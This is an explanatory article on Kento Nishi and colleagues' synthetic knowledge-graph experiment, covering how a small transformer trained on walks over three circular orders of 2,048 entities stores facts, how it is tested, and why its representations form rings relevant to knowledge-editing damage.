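# Kento Nishi's Synthetic Knowledge-Graph Setup: How Small Transformers Represent Structured Facts

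## The question behind the setup and where it came from

Kento Nishi's synthetic knowledge-graph setup is a controlled experiment on how a small neural network stores facts. The facts concern 2,048 invented entities, which have no properties except their places in three circular orders. Changing one stored fact in a language model after training often damages others, and Nishi, Okawa and colleagues (2024) built the setup to study this problem in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. Because they had defined all the facts themselves, they could compare the network's internal states with the true arrangement of the facts before and after an edit.

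### Transformers and knowledge graphs

The network is a transformer, the design behind most large language models, and it works on sequences of tokens. In ordinary text a token is a word or a piece of one, but in Nishi's world each entity is a single token. The network is trained to predict the next token. Given the start of a sequence, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to lower the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The procedure has no explicit goal of encoding facts or circles, so if the network ends up encoding them, it is because doing so lowers the loss.

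The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which then passes through two kinds of layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the sequence, so the vector at one token can include information about earlier tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Both kinds add their output to the vector they received. An attention layer and an MLP layer together make up a block, which researchers often call a layer, so a "2-layer" transformer has two of each. After the last block, the network converts the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities.

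The vector at a given layer and token position is a representation. Representations have a geometry, in that they can lie close together or far apart, and a set of them can form a line, a cluster or a loop. A main question in Nishi's experiment is whether this geometry matches the structure of the facts.

A knowledge graph makes the structure of facts explicit by recording each fact as a relation between two entities. Nishi and colleagues give the example "Alice is the advisor of Bob", which becomes the triple ("Alice", "advisor", "Bob"). In a diagram, Alice and Bob are dots and the fact is a labelled arrow from Alice to Bob. Some facts follow from others. If Alice is the advisor of Bob, then Bob is an advisee of Alice, even if no one has written that down. Relations can also be chained, so if Bob is the advisor of Carol, then Alice is the advisor of Carol's advisor. A model that had only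 memorised triples could repeat the ones it had seen but could not derive the ones that follow from them.

### The trouble with editing a fact

Facts go out of date, and retraining a large model is expensive. Knowledge editing is an attempt to avoid retraining by changing a trained model's weights directly, so that it gives a new answer for a chosen subject and relation. For example, an edit might replace the name of a country's president, and it is supposed to leave everything unrelated unchanged.

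That last condition proved hard to meet. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three language models, then tested the models on eight tasks unrelated to the edited facts, including arithmetic reasoning and summarisation. Scores tended to fall as edits accumulated. With one method, a single edit reduced scores to nearly zero on every task.

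An edit can also change too little. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a new fact usually implies others. If Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, he is also the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. They built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test for these implied facts, and found that editing methods could change the target fact but often failed to update the facts that depend on it.

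These studies measured the harm by its effect on a model's answers, which leaves open why it happens. Nishi and colleagues wanted to know whether editing distorts the representations of entities other than the one being edited. (Researchers are still working on the cause: *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, includes a theoretical analysis of how local weight changes can spread into general interference.)

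To judge whether an edit damaged a model, we first have to know what the edit should have done, and for facts about the real world nobody can specify that in full. Nishi and colleagues imagine editing the fact that Michael Jordan won the 1998 NBA MVP award so that the winner is Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether the edit should also reverse the fact that Jordan's team reached the finals that year, or move Miller to the Chicago Bulls.

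Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, make the same point more generally. Suppose a model is given the new fact that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. That fact doesn't determine whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. The problem is worst for the most drastic edits. If the moon were made of cheese, it's unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Even the right response to ordinary evidence depends on what else one believes, so a tester would need to know a model's background beliefs before calling its conclusions irrational. This is an old difficulty in the philosophy of belief revision, and it also applies to knowledge editing. As a result, a tester can't always tell whether a changed answer is a proper consequence of the edit or collateral damage.

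### What an invented world settles, and what it costs

An artificial knowledge graph is complete and has no real-world background, so the experimenter knows every entity, relation and fact in it. The experimenter also knows which facts the training text included and which of the omitted facts follow from them.

The design leaves some ambiguity about what an edit should do. If one entity in a circle gets a new neighbour, the old circle is no longer consistent, and it could be repaired in more than one way. But Nishi's three circular orders are independent, so however the circle is repaired, the many facts about the other two should stay the same. If the model's answers about those two get worse, the edit has done damage.

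Training from scratch also makes it easier to tell why an edited model fails. When an edited commercial model gives a wrong answer, the edit may have caused the error, or the model may never have learned the fact. Nishi and colleagues say they wanted to separate the failures of editing methods from the failures of the models themselves. A small model with a known training set makes that possible because researchers can test it thoroughly before editing it.

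Others have made similar choices. Hase and colleagues used a partly synthetic setup, training a transformer on sentences generated from facts in Wikidata, a public database. They then edited the model and compared it with an ideal reasoner that had seen the same data and updated its beliefs by the rules of probability. They concede that they had to simplify the problem to get this clean standard. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, also worked with language models whose knowledge they controlled.

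Nishi's world is simpler than one built from Wikidata and leaves out a lot. It has no grammar or paraphrase, and each entity has exactly one correct answer for each relation, whereas a real person can have several siblings or none. It also has no distinction between famous and obscure entities. Cohen and colleagues found that this distinction matters in real models, where editing entities that appear often in the training text led to more logical errors. They also found that larger models handled ripple effects better, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from a transformer with two blocks. Nishi and colleagues accept that larger models may behave in ways their framework misses. They argue that an editing method that fails in so simple a world probably shouldn't be trusted in a complicated one. That seems right, but a method that succeeds in the simple world would still need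 much more testing.

### Why circles

Nishi and colleagues chose circles for their artificial graph because cyclic patterns are common in everyday concepts, such as weekdays and months, and because pretrained language models already seemed to represent those concepts in circles. Their plots of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, showed months and weekdays arranged in loops. A circle is also practical for this experiment because it is a global shape built entirely from local facts about neighbours, and any break in it is visible in a plot.

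The main earlier evidence came from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They looked for concepts that a language model represents in more than one dimension, whereas many researchers had supposed that each concept is a single direction in the model's vector space. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild a model's representations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Because a circle spans two dimensions, they expected a sparse autoencoder to cover it with many dictionary vectors pointing in similar directions. They therefore clustered similar dictionary vectors, rebuilt the model's representations from one cluster at a time, and examined the results in two dimensions. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in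 calendar order. They also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

A circle in a plot might play no part in the model's behaviour, so the researchers tested whether changing a day's position on it would change the model's answers. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all 49 combinations of a weekday and a number from one to seven, and a similar set of 144 for months. At the word "Monday", they moved the representation's position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the representation with an average, so that no other trace of Monday remained there. In the early layers, this shifted the models' answers towards the new day almost as strongly as swapping in the entire representation from a prompt about that day. When they tried positions across the whole plane of the circle in Mistral, the answer depended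 mainly on the angle.

So the position on the circle identifies the day. This doesn't show that a model calculates by moving round the circle, and there was already a hint that it might not. GPT-2 had the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions right, about what blind guessing would give.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from the month question into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. The circle was already present at the word "August", but at the position where the model does the addition, it appeared only several layers after the sum. This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and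 colleagues, which changed the input to the calculation. But it means that finding a circle, and even showing that it affects the answer, isn't enough to show how the model reasons.

Engels and colleagues also reported that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the representation towards Sunday, as if the circle were a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times. The shifts were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and pushing the representation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle. Because Nishi's order consists of 2,048 distinct entities with nothing between one and the next, this result matters less for Nishi's purposes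 than the finding of Feucht and colleagues, which applies to any ring, including the ones Nishi's model would form.

### From graph navigation to a knowledge graph

The method of training a small transformer on text made from a graph came from an earlier paper, *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024). Its eight authors included Nishi and all five of Nishi's later co-authors on the editing paper. They wanted to know why language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. They generated graphs of 200 nodes joined by one-way edges, picked a start and a goal, sampled a path between them, and wrote it out as a string of tokens. A two-block transformer trained on these strings was better at judging whether two nodes were connected when it could list the nodes along the way.

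In a result that bears directly on the later work, Khona and colleagues found that a simplified version of the model, with a single attention layer, learned vectors that reflected distances in the graph. The fewer steps there were between a node and the goal, the better the node's vector tended to match the goal's. Something like a map had formed in the weights, although the training text contained only sequences of nodes. A simple procedure that always moved to the best-matching node solved 99.8 per cent of 500 unseen problems, compared with 99.6 per cent for the trained model.

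Nishi and colleagues kept the idea of turning walks on a graph into training text. They describe their sampling as random walks similar to those of Khona and colleagues, although the earlier walks all headed for a stated goal and the new ones have no destination. The larger change was to name the edges. In the navigation study, strings listed nodes without labelling the connections between them. The new setup puts relation tokens between the entities, so each step of the walk is a complete fact that researchers can ask the model about and later try to edit. Nishi and colleagues also arranged the same entities in several circular orders, so two entities can be neighbours in one circle and far apart in another.

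ML Anthology's *Nishi, Kento*, an online list of Nishi's publications, dates a workshop version of the navigation study to 2023 and the full paper to the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. The first preprint of the editing paper followed in October 2024. The final version, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2025, held that July. The order of the authors changed between the preprint and the final version. To check the results outside the artificial world, the preprint used the pretrained model GPT-2-XL, while the conference paper used Llama and Mamba.

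Calling the setup Nishi's is fair shorthand. According to the paper's contributions statement, Nishi and Ekdeep Singh Lubana conceived the project's direction and designed the main experimental setup, with input from Rahul Ramesh and Mikail Khona. Nishi led the experiments on the synthetic knowledge graph. Nishi, Lubana and Hidenori Tanaka proposed the hypothesis about why editing does harm, and Nishi and Maya Okawa devised and ran the tests on pretrained models. Lubana and Tanaka supervised the project.

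## The knowledge graph, the training data and the tests

Nishi's graph begins with 2,048 entities, each named by a number. The researchers arrange all of them around a circle in three random orders, called orders I, II and III.

Each order has eight relations, which link an entity to those one, two, three or four steps away in either direction. A relation's name gives the order, then the direction (C for clockwise, A for anti-clockwise), then the number of steps. For example, II_A3 means "three steps anti-clockwise in order II". The three orders have 24 relations in total. Every entity has exactly one answer for each relation, so the 2,048 entities give 2,048 × 24 = 49,152 single-relation facts.

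The places in order I run from 0 to 2,047, and *p*(*x*) is the place of entity *x*. Then (*x*, I_C*k*, *y*) is a fact when *p*(*y*) = *p*(*x*) + *k*, where the count starts again at 0 after 2,047. The anti-clockwise relations subtract *k* instead.

The relations differ in how much of the circle they connect. Following I_C1 repeatedly from any entity leads through all 2,048 before returning to the start. Following I_C2 skips every other entity, and because 2,048 is even, the path returns to its start after one lap with half the entities unvisited. The two-step relation therefore splits the circle into two separate cycles of 1,024. The four-step relation splits it into four cycles of 512, because 2,048 is also divisible by four. Three doesn't divide 2,048, so a path of three-step jumps misses its starting point on the first two laps and returns to it only on the third, after visiting every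 entity. In general, the number of cycles is the greatest common divisor of *k* and 2,048. A model trained only on I_C2 facts could not learn how the two halves of order I fit together without also seeing facts from I_C1 or I_C3.

The three orders have the same role in training. They take on different roles only when the researchers edit a fact, and these roles change from edit to edit. The order that contains the fact becomes the "edit" order. One of the other two, chosen at random, becomes the "retain" order, and the editing method may use its facts as examples of what to preserve. The last is the "test" order, which the method neither changes nor uses. With only two orders, the only check on unrelated facts would use the same facts the method was given to preserve.

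### An example with eight entities

A world of eight entities is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that, reading clockwise, the first two orders are:

- Order I: 1, 4, 7, 2, 8, 5, 3, 6 (and back to 1)
- Order II: 1, 3, 8, 6, 2, 4, 5, 7 (and back to 1)

In order I, the entity two steps clockwise from 1 is 7, so (1, I_C2, 7) is a fact. I_C2 then leads from 7 to 8, to 3, and back to 1. The other four entities, 4, 2, 5 and 6, form a second cycle. I_C3 leads from 1 through 2, 3, 4, 8, 6, 7 and 5 before returning to 1, so it forms a single cycle here too.

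The piece of training text "1 I_C2 7 II_A2 4 I_C1 II_C3 8" has eight tokens, which a program would produce as follows.

1. It picks 1 as the starting entity and writes it down.
2. It picks the relation I_C2 and writes it, then writes the answer, 7.
3. From 7 it picks II_A2. Two steps anti-clockwise in order II lead from 7 through 5 to 4, so it writes II_A2 and 4.
4. From 4 it picks two relations at once, I_C1 and II_C3. One step clockwise in order I leads to 7. Three steps clockwise in order II then lead from 7 through 1 and 3 to 8. The program writes both relations and the final answer, 8.

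The last step composes I_C1 and II_C3, but the program doesn't write the intermediate answer, 7, between them. The model therefore has to predict 8 without being given 7 at that step.

### Generating the training text

The full-sized generator works the same way. It picks the starting entity at random from all 2,048, each with equal probability. At each step it uses either one relation or two, with equal probability, draws each relation at random from the 24, and appends the entity they lead to. It stops at 16 tokens, even in the middle of a fact. Nishi and colleagues generated 100 million of these random walks.

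Much of this text is unpredictable by design. One of 24 equally likely relations follows each entity, so the average loss there cannot fall below ln 24, or about 3.2. After one relation, the next token is equally likely to be the answer or a second relation, so a perfect model would give the right entity a probability of about 0.5 and share the rest among the relations. The next token is certain only after a second relation. The model can learn about the circles only from predicting the entities that complete facts. To predict them, it needs only the previous entity and the relations after it, because earlier steps of the walk don't affect the answer.

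### The facts left out of training

Every fact has a reverse. If 7 is two steps clockwise from 1, then 1 is two steps anti-clockwise from 7, so (1, I_C2, 7) implies (7, I_A2, 1). To test whether the model could infer one direction from the other, the researchers withheld one direction of some pairs from the training text, with a probability of 2/3. A withheld fact could still be part of a composition. If (7, I_A2, 1) were withheld, the training text would never contain "7 I_A2 1", but it might contain "7 I_A2 II_C1 3", where the route from 7 to 3 passes through 1.

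The paper isn't entirely clear about how the rule worked. The main text describes holding out one direction for some pairs of *relations*, which suggests that a relation such as I_A2 might never have appeared alone with any entity. The appendix describes the rule in terms of *facts*, so that I_A2 would appear alone with some entities but not others. It also describes dropping sequences containing one direction "with fixed probability". Taken literally, that could mean each such sequence had a 2/3 chance of deletion, in which case the "withheld" facts would still have appeared hundreds of times each.

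The choice was probably made once for each pair of facts and then applied throughout, because the stated aim was to test what the model could not have memorised directly. With 24,576 pairs, that would mean about 16,400 facts, a third of the total, never appeared on their own.

### The model

The model is a 2-layer version of nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training small transformers. The paper lists a width of 24, so every representation is a vector of 24 numbers. Each attention layer has 12 heads, which move information between positions in parallel, so each head works with only two numbers.

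The model almost certainly trained for 150,000 steps, each on one batch of 256 sequences. The paper calls these "epochs", which normally means complete passes through the data, but that many passes through 100 million sequences would be an enormous amount of training for so small a model. The schedule for reducing the learning rate also runs for 150,000 iterations. On that reading, training used 38.4 million sequences, fewer than the generator produced, so the model would have had little chance to memorise whole sequences. It would have had ample opportunity to memorise the facts, however, because each non-withheld fact appeared more than 2,000 times on average.

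A model could store the answers in about a ninth of the space by learning the circles instead of memorizing each answer, according to a rough calculation that isn't in the paper. Naming one of 2,048 entities takes 11 bits, since 2¹¹ = 2,048, so listing the answers to all 49,152 single-relation questions would take 49,152 × 11, or about 541,000 bits. But all those answers follow from the order of the entities on the three circles. There are 2,048! ways to order the entities, and log₂(2,048!) is about 19,600, so three orders take about 59,000 bits. The 24 rules for reading answers off the circles add very little.

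At the listed width, and with nanoGPT's usual design, the model has about 65,000 weights, which hold about 2 million bits in total at the usual 32 bits each. Storing the complete list of answers would take more than eight bits per weight, and storing the three orders would take slightly less than one. The complete list would therefore fit in principle, though training would have to use the weights very efficiently. A list of the answers to every composition would not fit, because 24 × 24 pairs of relations and 2,048 starting points make nearly 1.2 million questions, and their answers would take 13 million bits.

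Training rewards a model only for correct predictions, but a small model can make more of them if it stores the facts compactly.

### Three tests

Nishi and colleagues tested the trained model by giving it an entity followed by one or two relations and checking the next token. They used three tests:

- **Direct recall** covers single-relation facts that appeared in training.
- **Logical inference** covers withheld facts whose reverse appeared in training.
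- **Compositional inference** covers pairs of relations that the researchers kept out of the training text.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before any editing.

| Test | Order I | Order II | Order III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 98.34 | 93.71 | 99.37 |
| Logical inference | 98.16 | 93.95 | 99.40 |
| Compositional inference | 88.15 | 79.31 | 93.50 |

Random guessing among the entities would score about 0.05 per cent. A model that had learned which eight entities lie within four steps of a given entity, but not which relation leads to each one, would score only 12.5 per cent on the single-relation tests.

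The model's accuracy on logical inference is within a quarter of a percentage point of its accuracy on direct recall in every order. It scores 6 to 14 points lower on compositions than on direct recall. Some drop is expected, because the model can get either of the two relations wrong. But if it answered two single-relation questions in a row, each as accurately as in direct recall, it would score about 97, 88 and 99 per cent on the three orders. Its actual scores are 5 to 9 points lower than that, so combining the relations causes additional errors.

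The gap between the orders is odder. All three are random circles of the same size with the same relations, and the generator treats them alike, yet the model makes ten times as many direct-recall errors in order II as in order III. This must be due to chance in the starting weights, the shuffles or the sample of text. A second training run might well have a different weakest order, and perhaps different averages too. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so we can't tell how typical these scores are.

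### Is it just memorisation?

The scores rule out the simplest form of memorisation, in which the model can produce only answers it has seen. Such a model would fail the logical inference test because the training text would mislead it. If "7 I_A2 1" never appears in training, then "7 I_A2" is always followed there by another relation, and a model that had memorised the text would predict a relation. Nishi's model predicts the right entity almost every time, which suggests that it applies what it has learned about I_A2 in general, even though that fact about 7 was missing from training.

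This also bears on the doubt about the withholding rule. If I_A2 had never appeared alone with any entity, the model could easily have learned that a second relation always follows it, and would probably have failed the test unless the scoring ignored relation tokens. The high scores fit better with individual facts being withheld. But they fit equally well with the facts only being made rarer, in which case the logical inference test would mostly be a second test of recall.

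Even if the facts were truly withheld, the test wouldn't isolate the step from a fact to its reverse, because the training text contains other evidence for the same answer. To complete "7 I_A2 II_C1" with 3, the model has to treat "7 I_A2" as if it were 1, which amounts to learning the withheld fact. Shorter steps also provide evidence. "7 I_A1 I_A1 1" reaches 1 in two single steps, and in the full-sized world five pairs of relations within an order add up to two steps anti-clockwise. So the model may have inferred the missing fact from its reverse or from compositions. Either would go beyond repeating the text, but only the first is the inference from "advisor" to "advisee" that Nishi and colleagues use to explain the test.

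Overlap between relations weakens the compositional test in a similar way. The pair I_C1 I_C2 always gives the same answer as I_C3, so the model could have learned the pair's answers from I_C3 facts. Nearly every pair within one order has an equivalent, even if it is only the same two relations reversed. Pairs that mix two orders have no such equivalent, because one step in order I followed by three in order II generally ends somewhere different from the same steps in reverse. These mixed pairs make up two thirds of all possible pairs and are the harder test. But the paper reports its results by order and doesn't explain how it classed mixed pairs or whether it included them. If the scores cover only pairs within an order, they are weaker evidence of composition than they appear.

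A more sophisticated kind of memorisation could also pass all three tests. The model might store a separate table of answers for each relation, fill the gaps with what it learns from compositions, and look up one table after another when given two relations. It would then not need to represent a circle. The storage calculation counts against this, since the tables would take nine times as much space as the three orders and the model has few weights to spare. But the calculation only shows that the tables would be less efficient, and the accuracy scores alone can't show which method the model uses.

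## Ring-shaped representations in the trained model

Nishi and colleagues wanted to know whether entities that are neighbours in the cyclic order are also close together in the model's internal states. They fixed one relation, such as I_C1, and varied the entity in front of it. For each prompt, they recorded the output of the second attention layer at the relation token, the last position before the answer. This gave them one point per entity in a 24-dimensional space. After that layer, only the second MLP layer and the final conversion to probabilities remain.

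### Drawing the points

They plotted the points with Isomap, a method that Joshua Tenenbaum and two colleagues published in 2000. Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path along these links between every pair of points. It then lays the points out in two or three dimensions so that straight-line distances match the path lengths as closely as possible.

A more common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the points vary most and drops the rest. Because PCA is linear, its projection of a loop that bends through many dimensions can flatten or cross itself even though the loop doesn't. Nishi and colleagues preferred Isomap to avoid this distortion, since they later wanted to see whether edits broke the loop.

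Isomap introduces its own distortions. If two stretches that are far apart along a loop pass close to each other, Isomap can falsely link them, and this shortcut pulls them together in the drawing. Even a perfect ring comes out bent. The path between opposite points on a circle is half the circumference, but the straight line between them is only about a third of the circumference, so no flat drawing can match all the path lengths. According to a calculation that isn't in the paper, a three-dimensional Isomap plot of a perfect ring rises and falls three times along the way around, by a third of the ring's radius.

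A more serious problem is that a plot can suggest more global structure than the vectors contain. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) warn that three-dimensional plots can mislead in this way. They imagine vectors that are similar to those of their immediate neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. Such vectors don't distinguish an entity 10 steps away from one 1,000 steps away, but Isomap would still produce a complete ring by following the links between neighbours. This case is impossible in Nishi's model, because at most 24 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in 24 dimensions, but similarity could still fade out after a few dozen steps. An Isomap ring is therefore good evidence that the model puts neighbours next to each other all the way round, but weaker evidence that the distances between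 far-apart entities are meaningful.

### What the plots show

Nishi and colleagues plotted the points at several stages of training and coloured them by their place in the order. The points gradually came to resemble a ring, most clearly towards the end.

Nishi et al. found a ring-shaped representation for all 24 relations, even though the facts of some relations don't form a single circle. The I_C4 facts, for example, form four separate cycles, so a ring that follows the full order must reflect what the model learned from other relations, such as I_C1. This is evidence against the model storing a separate table of answers for each relation, which the accuracy scores alone couldn't rule out.

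The ring appears at the last relation token but not at the entity token before it. Nishi and colleagues say this makes sense because the relation determines which of the three orders the question is about. In another test, they varied both the entity and the relation and plotted the results with PCA. The prompts clustered by the cyclic order of their last relation.

An entity's position on a ring depends on the relation as well as the entity, so it has no fixed place on one ring. In the eight-entity example, the neighbours of entity 1 are 4 and 6 in order I, but 3 and 7 in order II. A single ring can't place entity 1 between both pairs. The model can form a separate ring for each order only after the attention layers have brought the entity and the relation together.

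The entity's own vector may still contain information about the orders. The model most likely gets the entity's place from the table of token vectors, because the table holds about three quarters of the model's weights (calculated from the listed sizes, assuming nanoGPT's usual design). If each entity's vector encoded its places in all three orders, two vectors would be close together only if their entities were close in all three, which is rare when the orders are random. An Isomap plot of these vectors would then look like a cloud, even though they contained the information for three rings. One could test this by training a linear model to predict an entity's place in order I from its vector.

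### Does the ring show the question or the answer?

The ring may reflect the answer the model is about to give more than the entity it was asked about, and the plots can't distinguish the two. With the relation fixed, the answer is always the same number of steps from the entity, so colouring the points by answer would give the same picture turned by at most four of the ring's 2,048 places, or 0.7 degrees.

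Nishi and colleagues found one piece of evidence that seems to favour the answer. In the first MLP layer, prompts that used the same order and led to the same answer, such as entity 15, had similar inputs and outputs. A prompt for an unrelated fact, (1234, II_C2, 2007), had clearly different ones. This suggests that the model is close to the answer by the end of the first block.

But this comparison is too coarse to show whether the model represents the answer or only the starting entity. In a given order, single-relation questions with the answer 15 all start from entities within four steps of 15. These entities are close together on the ring, so their prompts would look alike even if the model represented only the starting entity. A sharper test would compare prompts that share an answer with prompts from the same small stretch of the ring whose answers are a step or two apart.

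If the ring does reflect the answer, it is how the model represents its result shortly before output, and we would learn less about how the model got there. It would still be a real finding about the geometry, because answering correctly requires only that different answers have different states, not that neighbouring answers have similar ones.

### From short links to a whole ring

The training text never describes a circle. Its longest jump within one order is eight steps, which occurs when one four-step relation follows another in the same direction. Three papers from 2026 help explain how such short links could produce a global shape, though none of them studies a setup quite like Nishi's.

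Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers and other networks to memorise graphs one link at a time, by predicting a neighbour of a given node. The node vectors came to reflect the shape of the whole graph, although the network could have used a lookup table, with arbitrary node vectors and a weight matrix recording which nodes were linked. In a transformer trained on a cycle of 15 nodes, the similarity between two nodes' vectors fell gradually with their distance around the cycle, up to the opposite side, even though the training data had paired only neighbours.

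The usual explanations didn't account for this geometry. The same networks could store the links as a lookup table when the researchers froze the node vectors, so they had the capacity for one. A wide network learned the lookup table in two training steps but took about 100 to learn the geometry. And for a graph with as few links as a cycle, the table takes at most about twice as much space as the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the shape to the graph's leading eigenvectors, which are patterns that vary slowly from node to node, but they don't explain why training favours these patterns over a lookup table.

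Most of this puzzle doesn't arise for Nishi's model, because there were ordinary reasons for it to learn the circles. They take far less space than a full list of answers, and the training text also includes compositions, which are questions that take two steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that earlier studies, including Nishi's, involved some global training signal or hidden structure. On a circle, "three steps clockwise" is also the same rotation from any starting point, so one small set of weights could serve all 2,048 entities, and two rotations in a row would answer a composition. This is a guess about the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama has a circle of months but does the sum by ordinary addition, so Nishi's model may not rotate anything either.

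Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the text instead of the network. They assume that how often two words appear near each other, relative to their overall frequencies, depends only on the distance between them on an underlying scale. For example, January and February should be related in the same way as June and July. They prove that a word-embedding model, which learns one fixed vector per word from such counts, then represents each month by pairs of coordinates of the form *a*ₙ(cos *n*θ, sin *n*θ), where θ is the month's angle on the circle. The first pair places the months on a circle, and later pairs add ripples to it. The amplitudes *a*ₙ shrink as *n* grows, so the circle dominates.

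The months still formed a circle in the correct order even when Karkada and colleagues removed all the co-occurrences of one month with another from their Wikipedia statistics. Other seasonal words preserved the circle, since "ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August". Similar redundancy may help Nishi's model handle withheld facts, because the remaining facts determine the same order many times over.

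*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, by Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), extends this result to other symmetries. If a group of rearrangements, such as moving every month forward by the same amount, leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, that group determines which shapes the word vectors can form. For example, rotations of a sphere lead to spherical patterns for stars and constellations. For months, the symmetry is only approximate in real text. In a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, distance around the calendar accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the co-occurrence measure. The resulting circle was nearly regular, with a median of 31 degrees between consecutive months, compared with 30 for perfect spacing.

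Within a single order, Nishi's world fits the symmetry assumption better than months do. If every entity moves one place clockwise in order I, all the facts about order I keep the same form, except for which ones are randomly withheld. But the same move scrambles orders II and III. For three random orders of this size, the only rearrangement that preserves all three is almost certainly the one that moves nothing. The assumption behind both theories therefore fails for the entities taken alone. The eigenvector account has the same problem. If we pool all the links and ignore their labels, each entity has about 24 neighbours from three unrelated circles, and the leading patterns of that graph would generally mix the orders.

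The symmetry returns once a relation specifies one order, which is also where the rings appear. This makes the rings unsurprising, but the theorems don't prove that they should appear, because they concern fixed word vectors, whereas Nishi's points are states that a transformer computes from an entity and a relation. Storan and colleagues say that applying their theorems to a language model's internal states depends on an empirical premise.

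### Why a large ring may not be a plain circle

If representations follow the leading eigenvectors, a ring of 2,048 entities should look quite different from a ring of 12 months. The following calculation is this reference's own and considers only one order.

We can write the links of a graph as a matrix, with a 1 wherever two entities are linked and a 0 elsewhere. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers over the entities that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. On a circle these patterns are waves, and wave *m* rises and falls *m* times in one trip round. When each of 2,048 entities has links to those one to four steps away in both directions, the eigenvalue of wave *m* is

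2 × [cos(2π*m*/2048) + cos(4π*m*/2048) + cos(6π*m*/2048) + cos(8π*m*/2048)].

For 12 months with links only to the nearest neighbours, it is 2 cos(2π*m*/12).

| Wave *m* | 2,048 entities, links of 1 to 4 steps | 12 months, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 7.9997 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 7.9989 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.972 | (same as wave 2) |

Wave 0 is constant, so it gives no information about an entity's position. Each of the other waves in the large ring's column has a sine and a cosine, which together give two coordinates. Over one full pass through the entities in order, the coordinates for wave 1 go around a circle once, and those for wave 10 go around ten times.

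For months, wave 1 is much stronger than wave 2, so a model that favoured the strongest patterns would represent them as a plain circle. In the large ring, the first 16 waves are all within 1 per cent of the maximum strength, and representing them all would take 32 coordinates, more than the model's 24. We should therefore expect a closed loop that winds through many dimensions.

The faster waves also make neighbouring entities easier to distinguish, which matters because the model has to output exactly the right one. Neighbours are only 0.18 degrees apart on a plain circle, but 1.8 degrees apart on wave 10. The slow waves show which part of the circle an entity is in.

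But the eigenvalues alone don't determine how many waves a trained model uses. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a network with only an input and an output layer represented a small cycle in just two dimensions, although the eigenvalues alone would predict more. The bias toward the slowest waves was weaker in networks with a layer in between. Nishi's model is deeper still and has to distinguish far more entities, so a winding loop seems more likely, but this remains a prediction.

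In Nishi and colleagues' three-dimensional Isomap plots, differently coloured stretches of the ring overlap, which fits this prediction. They say the projection squashes a high-dimensional ring into a torus (a doughnut shape). Isomap should be able to unwind even a very twisted loop if it links each point only to its neighbours along the loop. The overlap therefore suggests that stretches far apart along the loop pass close enough to each other for Isomap to link them. This would happen if the loop combined slow and fast waves.

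To make the rings easier to compare before and after an edit, they also made tidier plots, using the model's own answers to restrict which entities enter the distance calculation. They argue that this adds no knowledge of the true orders. But the unedited model's single-relation answers are mostly correct, so using them comes close to using the true orders. The original plots are therefore better evidence that the ring exists.

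### Other structures, in the prompt and in the weights

Such shapes can also arise without training on a graph. *In-Context Learning of Representations*, a paper Nishi co-authored for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, studied language models prompted with a random walk on a lattice. Karkada and colleagues describe the models' representations as taking on a geometry shaped by the prompt. The graph was in the context and the weights stayed fixed, whereas Nishi's small model has to store its orders in the weights and gets only a few tokens of context.

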